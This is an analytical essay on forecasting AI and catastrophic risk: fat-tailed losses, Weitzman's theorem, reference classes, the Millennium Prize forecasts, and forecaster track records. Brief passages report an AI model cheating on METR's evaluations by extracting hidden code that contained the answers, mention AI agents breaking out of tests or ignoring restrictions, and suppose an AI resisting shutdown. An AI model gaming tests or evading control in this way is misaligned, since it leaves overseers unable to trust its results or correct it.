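In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues set out the formula with the integral and argue that skill at estimating the first term gives no information about the whole. The first term can even fall while the whole rises. Suppose new safeguards stop most AI accidents but make the remaining ones worse, so that the chance of a loss above $1 billion falls from 1% to 0.5% while the tail index falls from 2 to 1.1. A forecaster would be right to report that the probability had halved, but the expected loss from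 such events would have risen from $20 million to $55 million.

The rejoinder also gives a new result on how an error in a probability affects the estimated size of the loss that has that probability. Under a power law, that size is proportional to the probability raised to the power −1/α. With the epidemic index of 0.62, mistaking a 0.5% chance for a 1% chance changes the estimated size by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1.4 for an index of 2. If the uncertainty about the probability extends towards zero, the average error in the size can be infinite. This is correct but a little less alarming than it sounds, because a cap on the size makes the average error finite, and forecasters who answer questions with a fixed threshold don't need to convert probabilities into sizes.

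Part of the exchange is just a quarrel about track records. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about how his own investment strategies had performed, and he and his co-authors replied that a single track record is anecdotal. They then asked why superforecasters aren't rich, which invites the same sort of anecdote. They also asked whether raising the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. It might not, but Tetlock and colleagues had already given a harder case. In it, a president raises his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019. If the sizes of pandemics stay the same, that change multiplies the expected loss by ten, whatever the tail index and the cap. Taleb and his co-authors answer neither this case nor the argument about tacit probabilities in their rejoinder.

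Taleb's side has established that even an accurate probability can't replace an expected loss when the tail is fat and the payoff is unbounded. Tetlock's side has shown that a person deciding whether to act still needs the probability, and uses one even when refusing to state it. The two results are compatible because the expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. Neither side had the data to determine whether anyone can estimate that probability well for rare disasters.

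### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the danger has come from potentially enormous losses, but the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem even when the physical loss cannot exceed everything people have. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra unit is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk, so the unit is worth more to poorer people. With η = 2, a unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much to one left with a hundredth.

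To get the value today, we average C^(−η) over everything that might happen and discount for time. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets y = ln C and writes this average as the integral of e^(−ηy) · f(y), where f is the probability density of y. Weitzman's crucial point is that even if f is a bell curve, we don't know its width and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the width produces a new curve whose tails fall only as a power of y. As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, which is faster than the tail shrinks, so the average is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

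Weitzman made the result finite by introducing something like the value that governments put on a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or of the natural world. He therefore didn't conclude that people should give up everything they have. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which he thought was "presumably very big". This dependence is the useful part of the theorem.

William Nordhaus, an economist who had built much of the standard analysis of climate policy, made the main criticism of Weitzman's theorem. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that the theorem requires a fat tail and also harm that grows without limit as consumption nears zero, and grows faster than the probability shrinks. He thinks the assumption of unlimited harm is unrealistic. If an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero, a society with Weitzman's preferences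 would pay $10 trillion to deflect it even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that the tails of their distribution were too thin for the theorem to apply.

His other objection matters more to someone choosing a policy, because the theorem doesn't include policies. If the expected harm from asteroids is infinite but we could do nothing to stop the largest ones, those asteroids shouldn't affect what we do about the rest. A better test is to include rarer and rarer events and see whether the best choice keeps changing. He imagines a rule setting the minimum distance between buildings and a fault line. Suppose planning for the worst earthquake in a century gives 100 metres. If planning for still rarer earthquakes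 keeps raising the distance without limit, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best policy. If the distance levels off, the analysis still works, though the extremes may matter a great deal.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the theorem's technical form. In that weaker form, his point still holds despite the criticism. When the worst case is close to total loss, the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on how bad the analyst judges total loss to be, which forecasters cannot determine.

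### Extinction, catastrophe and total AI damage

Human extinction does not vary in size. If only people now alive count, the loss is about eight billion lives, and the expected loss is that number times the probability. Taleb classes life and death as a simple payoff, but not epidemics. His argument is therefore no reason to reject a probability of extinction from AI. Other reasons to doubt such a number concern the probability itself.

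For lesser disasters, the tail matters more the further the cap is above the threshold. Suppose an "AI catastrophe" means that at least 10% of humanity dies, so the toll lies between 0.8 and 8 billion. The average toll would be about 1.5 billion deaths with a tail index of 2, and about 3.7 billion with the epidemic index of 0.62. This 2.5-fold difference is modest compared with the usual disagreements about the probability. But if the question is about an AI accident that kills at least ten people, the same cap and indices give an average toll of either 20 deaths or about 64,000. We have no particular reason to think that AI accidents have the tail of epidemics, but no record to rule it out. If a forecaster gives a probability of "AI catastrophe" without a threshold, nobody can turn it into an expected death toll.

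"Total AI damage" is the hardest of these to estimate because it has no upper limit and, if AI losses resemble cyber losses, a few of the largest events will make up most of it. Many organisations may rely on the same AI model, so one fault could hit them all at once, as a bad software update did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Asking forecasters for the chance of passing several thresholds would help. A 1% chance of losses above $1 billion implies a tail index of about 1.1 if the chance of losses above $10 billion is 0.08%, and an index of 2 if it is 0.01%. But this comparison depends on forecasters being able to tell 0.08% from 0.01%, and a record on questions between 10% and 90% is little evidence that they can.

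Extinction is still a yes-or-no event when we count future generations, but the loss then includes everyone who would otherwise have lived, and reasonable guesses at that number differ by many powers of ten. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. If we count only the living, it saves 800,000 lives on average. With 800 billion future people the figure is about 80 million, and with 800 trillion it is 80 billion. If someone's probability distribution for the number of future people has a tail index of 1 or less, they can't calculate an expected figure without choosing a cap, and the cap will largely determine the answer.

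Some decisions don't depend on how many people the future holds. If two safety measures cost the same and their only effect is to lower the chance of extinction, the one that lowers it more is better. The number does matter when the choice is between a safety measure and, say, a malaria programme for people alive today.

Whether future people count also affects how disasters compare. If only people alive now count, a catastrophe that kills 95% of them is nearly as bad as extinction, with 7.6 billion deaths instead of 8 billion. If future people count too, how bad it is depends mostly on whether the survivors recover. The Metaculus question about a 95% fall in population doesn't cover recovery, so someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would need a separate forecast for that.

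## Finding a reference class and testing whether it still holds

Most estimates of how likely an event is begin with a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in a class of similar past cases. The counting is easy, but choosing the class is not. Suppose someone wants the chance that humans die out in the next century. Humans are mammals, so the history of mammals seems a fair place to start, but it contains several possible classes. In round numbers:

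| Class | Record | Extinctions per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species in the fossil record | A species lasts about a million years on average | 0.01% |
| Mammal species since 1500 | Some 80 of about 6,000 died out | 0.25% |
| Large mammals of North America after humans arrived | About 70% of genera vanished, in perhaps 3,000 years | 4% |

The last rate is 400 times the first, though both counts are correct. A forecaster who uses the fossil record assumes that the coming century will be ordinary, while one who uses the North American mammals assumes that a more capable rival is about to arrive. The choice of class therefore already settles much of what the forecaster wanted to find out.

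### Whether extinction through AI has a class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no choice of reference class can be justified for extinction through AI. An estimate from past cases is only as good as the match between the process behind those cases and the process behind the new one. For coin tosses, the match is very close. Insurers who pick different sets of drivers might get accident risks that differ by 20%, an acceptable difference for them. The match is weaker for political events and weaker still for extinction through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a matter of degree, so they don't deny that one can name a class, but they object that none of the proposed classes bears on the two things in doubt: whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI, and whether people would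 lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability for human extinction by asteroid, even though it, like extinction by AI, has never happened. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy increases. Suppose impacts of some low energy happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times as rare. An impact with a million times the energy then happens about once in 260,000 years. Scientists can separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe.

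The same extrapolation goes wrong when no physical law supports it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applied it to terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years whose death tolls follow a power law. Extending the power law to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent also moved between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven powers of ten a change of 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000. Even for asteroids, titotal points out, nobody can calculate from past impacts whether people would manage to deflect the next large one.

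Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about unusual events, because he thinks they usually belong to several classes at once. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of "Grexit", the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. The approach is also useful in practice, because if several classes give similar rates, the choice among them hardly matters, and if the rates differ by a factor of 400, the forecaster at least knows that they barely narrow down the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Grexit was far less unusual than extinction through AI. That seems right, since all of Tetlock's classes for Grexit consist of things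 governments have done before.

Defenders of AI forecasts reply that people can forecast usefully without a clear reference class. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy, compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern US presidential election using only the results before 1804, but he still thought nuclear forecasts were worth attempting. Forecasters can also revise a probability as evidence comes in. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January. Al Jazeera published an article entitled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on 9 February, but the forecast reached 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

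The Ukraine forecast is good evidence that a crowd can combine confusing signs better than a newspaper reader can. However, Russia had invaded neighbours before, troops were visibly gathering, and the answer came within weeks. A forecaster can revise a probability of AI extinction just as diligently without ever learning whether the initial estimate was about right. The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting too. Anyone who calls a risk negligible has given it a low probability, and the lack of a reference class doesn't support a low number any more than a high one.

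### Four classes for an AI catastrophe

The extinction of other species is the broadest of the proposed classes. As the table shows, it can support estimates from 0.01% to several percent per century. It doesn't account for humans living on every continent, noticing threats and being able to change their behaviour in response, or for the fact that no other species has built the thing that endangered it. The fossil rate is probably best read as an estimate of the danger from everything except human technology.

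People who expect AI to transform the economy often compare it to the industrial revolution. If we count that and the invention of farming as the only two changes of their kind in about 10,000 years, the rate is 2% per century. Years may be the wrong unit, though, because far more people are now looking for inventions than in the Stone Age. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its experts gave, on average, a 32% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least the impact of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, so they evidently didn't rely on the 2% rate. We also can't infer the rate of catastrophes from the rate of transformations, because humanity survived both earlier ones and two cases are too few to show that it generally does. And advanced AI could choose its own means to an end, which steam engines couldn't, and this is the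 feature that worries people most.

Accidents with technology supply far more cases. They suggest that failures are common, that most are small, and that engineers learn from them. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, among the deadliest on record, killed perhaps 170,000 people. An accident that killed 10% of humanity would be almost 5,000 times as large, so estimating its probability from past accidents would require the kind of extrapolation that failed for terrorism. Past accidents would also be a poor guide if a highly capable AI system worked against the people trying to shut it down, since nothing comparable happens when engineers repair a dam. Counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help much. titotal expects that there are too few for a good trend line, and that a line fitted anyway would probably give a very low chance of extinction that applied to today's technology,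 not to the systems people fear.

The most alarming reference class is encounters between a group and a more capable one. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and European colonists took most of the Americas from the people living there. These cases suggest that the weaker side usually loses badly, but any list made from memory will be skewed because people remember conquests better than encounters that led to trade. The stronger groups also needed the same land and food as the weaker ones, who had no say in what the newcomers wanted, whereas AI developers try to shape their systems' aims, with imperfect results. More importantly, using this class assumes that AI is already more capable than humanity and has conflicting aims. At best, it gives a probability of disaster if that assumption is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor are asking about the assumption itself.

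### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By August 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP then asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and the middle half ranged from 3% to 20%. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

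One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 per year. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). With about 2.3 years left until the end of 2027, this gives 9%. The same formula gives 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. For the first two dates, the median expert's answer almost exactly matched the result of assuming that progress in AI made no difference.

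This may be a coincidence. Many experts with low forecasts cited the one solution in 25 years, but those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or argued that AI changed the situation completely. The choice of reference class was also disputable. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, rejects "one in 25 years" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He says the problems had been around for about 100 years on average and one had been solved. That rate gives only about 2% by 2027.

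On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal AI system, that a smoothly moving fluid described by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

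One success would not have discredited the 10%, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Two are harder to explain, because the chance of two or more solutions by the end of 2027 would have been about 0.4% if the old rate had still held. The rate had almost certainly changed, and the reason was the use of AI. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how the company set its model on all six remaining problems on 1 September, eventually running as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The 25-year record measured how fast human mathematicians solve such problems, so it contained no information about how fast AI agents would solve them.

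Some evidence available in 2025 was a better guide than the base rate. That January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was wrong about who would solve it, but his date was off by only about two months. Mayland, who called this statement the biggest influence on his forecast, gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. But in June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems, and a forecaster had no obvious way to tell whether to believe Hassabis or the president.

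The signs became clearer over the course of 2026. In February, Harvard (2026) quoted one of its mathematics professors as saying that AI was, at least for the moment, "not so good at making a creative leap". In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In July, AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials from 1939, and *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) described the reaction. After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, when the old rate would have implied about 1%. They had noticed the change, but the Riemann hypothesis was still settled against their expectations. Professional mathematicians did no better. Terence Tao had recently speculated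 that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

### How LEAP's question may still resolve as "no"

AI has solved two Millennium problems, but the answer to LEAP's forecasting question for 2027 could still be recorded as "no". A "yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

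The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet, and it requires general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't be considered before September 2028. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of these rules. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication.

LEAP's criteria don't mention the prize, however, so a statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute might be enough. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes that problem as "apparently" settled. In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation. A strict judge would say that the institute has reported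 announcements but not yet confirmed a solution. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, the panel might doubt that the result needed AI.

If the answer is "no", the median expert's 10% will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while someone who foresaw both proofs and said 90% would get a much worse 0.81. The experts may score well because of a rule that some of them had never read, even though the base rate they used had stopped applying.

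### Predicting knowledge and extending trends

Mathematical proofs are a good test of a general argument against forecasting. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), extended this argument to estimates of whether civilisation will survive the century, which he calls prophecy. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and their chances, but the fate of civilisation depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, so Deutsch thinks we don't even know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

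The argument shows that no one can know the content of a discovery in advance. A mathematician who could predict every step of next year's proof would already have the proof. But predicting that a proof will arrive requires much less. Moore's Law is the usual example of a trend that people extended successfully without knowing what would sustain it. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. No engineer at the time could have explained how to make a chip with tens of billions, but doubling the count every two years for 50 years gives 77 billion, and in 2021 Apple sold a chip with 57 billion.

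LEAP's experts disagreed partly about whether the reference class still held. Several with low forecasts argued that the Millennium problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, which current AI couldn't make. Many with high forecasts pointed to rising scores on mathematics tests and to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scores turned out to be the better guide, although they measured much easier work and couldn't have been used to predict which problem would be solved first.

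But a trend line predicts only the quantity it measures, and the trend can stop without warning. Processor clock speeds also rose for decades, then stalled in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing. A perfect forecast of transistor counts in 1971 would not have predicted social media. Deutsch's argument therefore applies much more strongly to forecasts of an AI catastrophe than to forecasts of AI's test scores. A catastrophe depends on what people will learn about building AI and about controlling it, and nobody has a long series of measurements of the balance between the two. The argument doesn't favour optimism, because if we can't know what knowledge people will create, we can't count on them creating it in time.

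### What survivors can't observe

A record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. Suppose half of all inhabited planets have a 10% chance of extinction each century, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 20 centuries, about 12% of the dangerous planets and 98% of the safer ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all of these surviving planets find the same record of 20 centuries without an extinction. They would be making a serious mistake if they treated that record as a direct measurement of the danger.

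Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Someone who thinks she might not have survived will reason that most survivors live on safe planets, and will put the chance that hers is safe at 89%. Someone who thinks she could only ever have found herself on a planet with survivors may treat her survival as no evidence either way, and stay at 50%. The first view seems more natural because survival was less likely on the dangerous planets, but the dispute is unsettled.

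One way to avoid this selection effect is to use events that leave observers alive, or evidence that doesn't depend on their survival. Craters on the Moon, for example, record large impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived one. The effect is probably small for AI so far. There has been no superintelligent AI, so we have no record of surviving it that could bias a base rate.

Milder forms of selection matter more for the AI risks that people can count. In *Issues in Identifying Economic Crises*, De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz argue that economists adapt their idea of a crisis to the latest ones and leave out averted crises. A list of AI accidents has the same gap if nobody reports the failures that safeguards caught. The list then gives the accident rate with safeguards in place, which is too low an estimate for anyone considering removing them. The Millennium problems were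 also selected, since the institute chose only problems still unsolved in 2000. Fermat's Last Theorem was left out because Andrew Wiles had proved it a few years earlier. A list drawn up in 1990 might have included it and shown a faster rate of solutions.

### Tests for a class

Before relying on a base rate, a forecaster should check the mechanism behind it, the stability of the rate and the number of cases.

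Checking the mechanism means asking what produced the past cases and whether the same thing would produce the new one. It helps to write down the most important feature of the new case that the old ones lack. For asteroids, it is hard to name one apart from human attempts at deflection. For the Millennium problems in 2025, it was a new kind of solver. Many of LEAP's experts named this feature but had no way to quantify it.

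A forecaster can check whether the rate is stable by splitting the record into earlier and later parts and comparing them. The terrorism data fail this check. When there are too few cases to split, easier events of the same kind can give early warning that the rate is changing. AI started solving famous mathematical problems outside the Clay list in May 2026, four months before it solved Navier–Stokes. A forecaster can also decide in advance what would make her drop a reference class, for example "AI settles a conjecture that specialists have worked on for 50 years". That rule would have been triggered in May, when AI settled the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

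Even if the rate never changes, the precision of any estimate depends on the number of cases. With one solution in 25 years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one per 1,000 years to one per 4.5 years. At those rates, the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 would have been between 0.2% and 40%. With a range that wide, the 9% estimate would have been a weak basis for a forecast even if AI had made no difference. With ten cases, the same method gives the rate to within about a factor of two in either direction.

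When a field changes quickly, it is hard to find a reference class that is both large and stable. Including older cases makes the class larger, but they arose under conditions that no longer hold, and there are few recent cases to use instead. For example, two Millennium Prize problems were solved within eleven weeks, and a rate based on only those two cases would predict that the remaining four will be solved in about five months. Incidents in which AI agents break out of tests or ignore restrictions are now common enough to form a reference class, but the agents involved are changing just as fast as the field.

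## What the record shows on forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster's past answers are also a reference class, and probably the most useful one for deciding how far to trust the next answer. Forecasters have made numerical forecasts on more than 200 AI questions that have since resolved. Most of these questions concern test scores, spending, publications or company announcements. A few concern regulation or risk, and none concerns a catastrophe.

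### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

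By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
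| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

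In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

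However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule does well on such questions, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The average over all 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to how well people forecast AI.

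### Four surprises with a common cause

If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probability that all four would happen would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000. This figure is much weaker evidence of terrible calibration than it seems.

A product of four probabilities is small even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If all four results landed exactly on her medians, the product would be 1/16. If we read the percentages in the table as the chance of a result at least that good, she would get a product as low as the superforecasters' 3 in 100,000 about 0.8% of the time, and one as low as the experts' 0.2% about 13% of the time. So even if the four results are independent, the superforecasters' answers look biased, while the experts' could be ordinary bad luck.

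The outcomes were also far from independent. Large language models, trained in similar ways by a few companies, took all four tests, so anyone who underestimated how quickly those models would improve would be wrong about mathematics, exams and reading together. In the extreme case, if the Olympiad gold, the most surprising result, were certain to be accompanied by the others, the joint probability would be the same as that of the gold alone, 2.3%. That is more than 700 times the figure for independent outcomes.

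If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the average error over n questions is as informative as an average over n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The four XPT questions count as 1.6 independent questions if the correlation is 0.5, and as 1.2 if it is 0.8. Adding more questions about the same years hardly helps, because this equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred benchmark questions count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

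The small number of years on record seriously limits any claim that forecasters are well or poorly calibrated on AI. Someone who has forecast thirty benchmarks for one year has mostly shown whether she guessed that year's pace of progress correctly. Testing her calibration requires forecasts from years of both fast and slow progress.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

Two LEAP forecasts made after the XPT both look too low. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in the geopolitical tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, so their record there is weak evidence of whether they can forecast benchmarks.

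The first forecast concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best accuracy to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. The score is imprecise. According to a note under the article, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But the forecast was for the best score so far, which can never fall, so a lucky run counts permanently. Forecasters who predict a typical model's score instead of the luckiest model's will be too low on every question worded this way.

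The second forecast concerned the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks to establish each task's length. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time (or 50%, for the version most often cited). An 80% horizon of two hours describes how hard a task the model can handle, not how long the model works.

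Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

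Extrapolating past growth helps explain the forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, and METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. Over the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 1.5 × 2^(255/210), or 3.5 hours, at the historical rate and to 5.6 hours at the 2025 rate. The median panelist's answer almost exactly matched the historical trend, much as the median forecast for the Millennium Prize problems had matched the old rate of solutions. Experts' longer-term forecasts fell below even that trend, which would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

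How wrong the 2026 forecast turns out to be will depend partly on METR's measurements. In August, METR's page still listed the May value as its newest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have supplied another in June, but METR (2026) detected more cheating by that model than by any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 50% horizon as about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and over 270 hours if METR counts them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

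In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new plot that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Whoever resolves LEAP's question will have to decide whether a value from the new tasks counts.

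Even the old measurements carry considerable error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to include uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasting how fast the horizon grows is therefore safer than forecasting when it will pass eight hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early trend gave forecasters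 no good reason to expect the same growth beyond 30 minutes, though the trend did continue and then sped up.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys of AI researchers suggest the same bias, although most of their questions haven't resolved. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later. The report also describes two contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, one in 2021 with professional superforecasters and a follow-up for 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in both, and experts underestimated it even more. In the XPT, however, the experts came closer, so it would be rash to assume that either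 group is always more accurate.

When a question is still open, we can look at how forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues report that in one year the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A large revision doesn't prove bias, because news can justify it. But a forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction should do so now, so years of revisions in the same direction suggest that people have been reacting too slowly. Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. As with the XPT benchmarks, these changes have a common cause and shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. Framing the question differently can also shift the researchers' answer by ten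 to 15 years, as much as a year of news did.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has a longer scored record on AI than LEAP. In 2023 Metaculus scored its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the community had an average error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for somebody who considered every value in the allowed range equally likely.

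Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller sample. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, the forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the probabilities were close to 50%. This is a fair reply to the criticism, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were well calibrated, because 64 questions are too few to distinguish good calibration from mediocre. The simulation also treats the questions as independent. Comparing the forecasts with a constant guess of 50% is too easy a test as well. If, say, only 28% of the events had happened, someone who knew only that rate could have scored 0.202 by forecasting 28% for every question.

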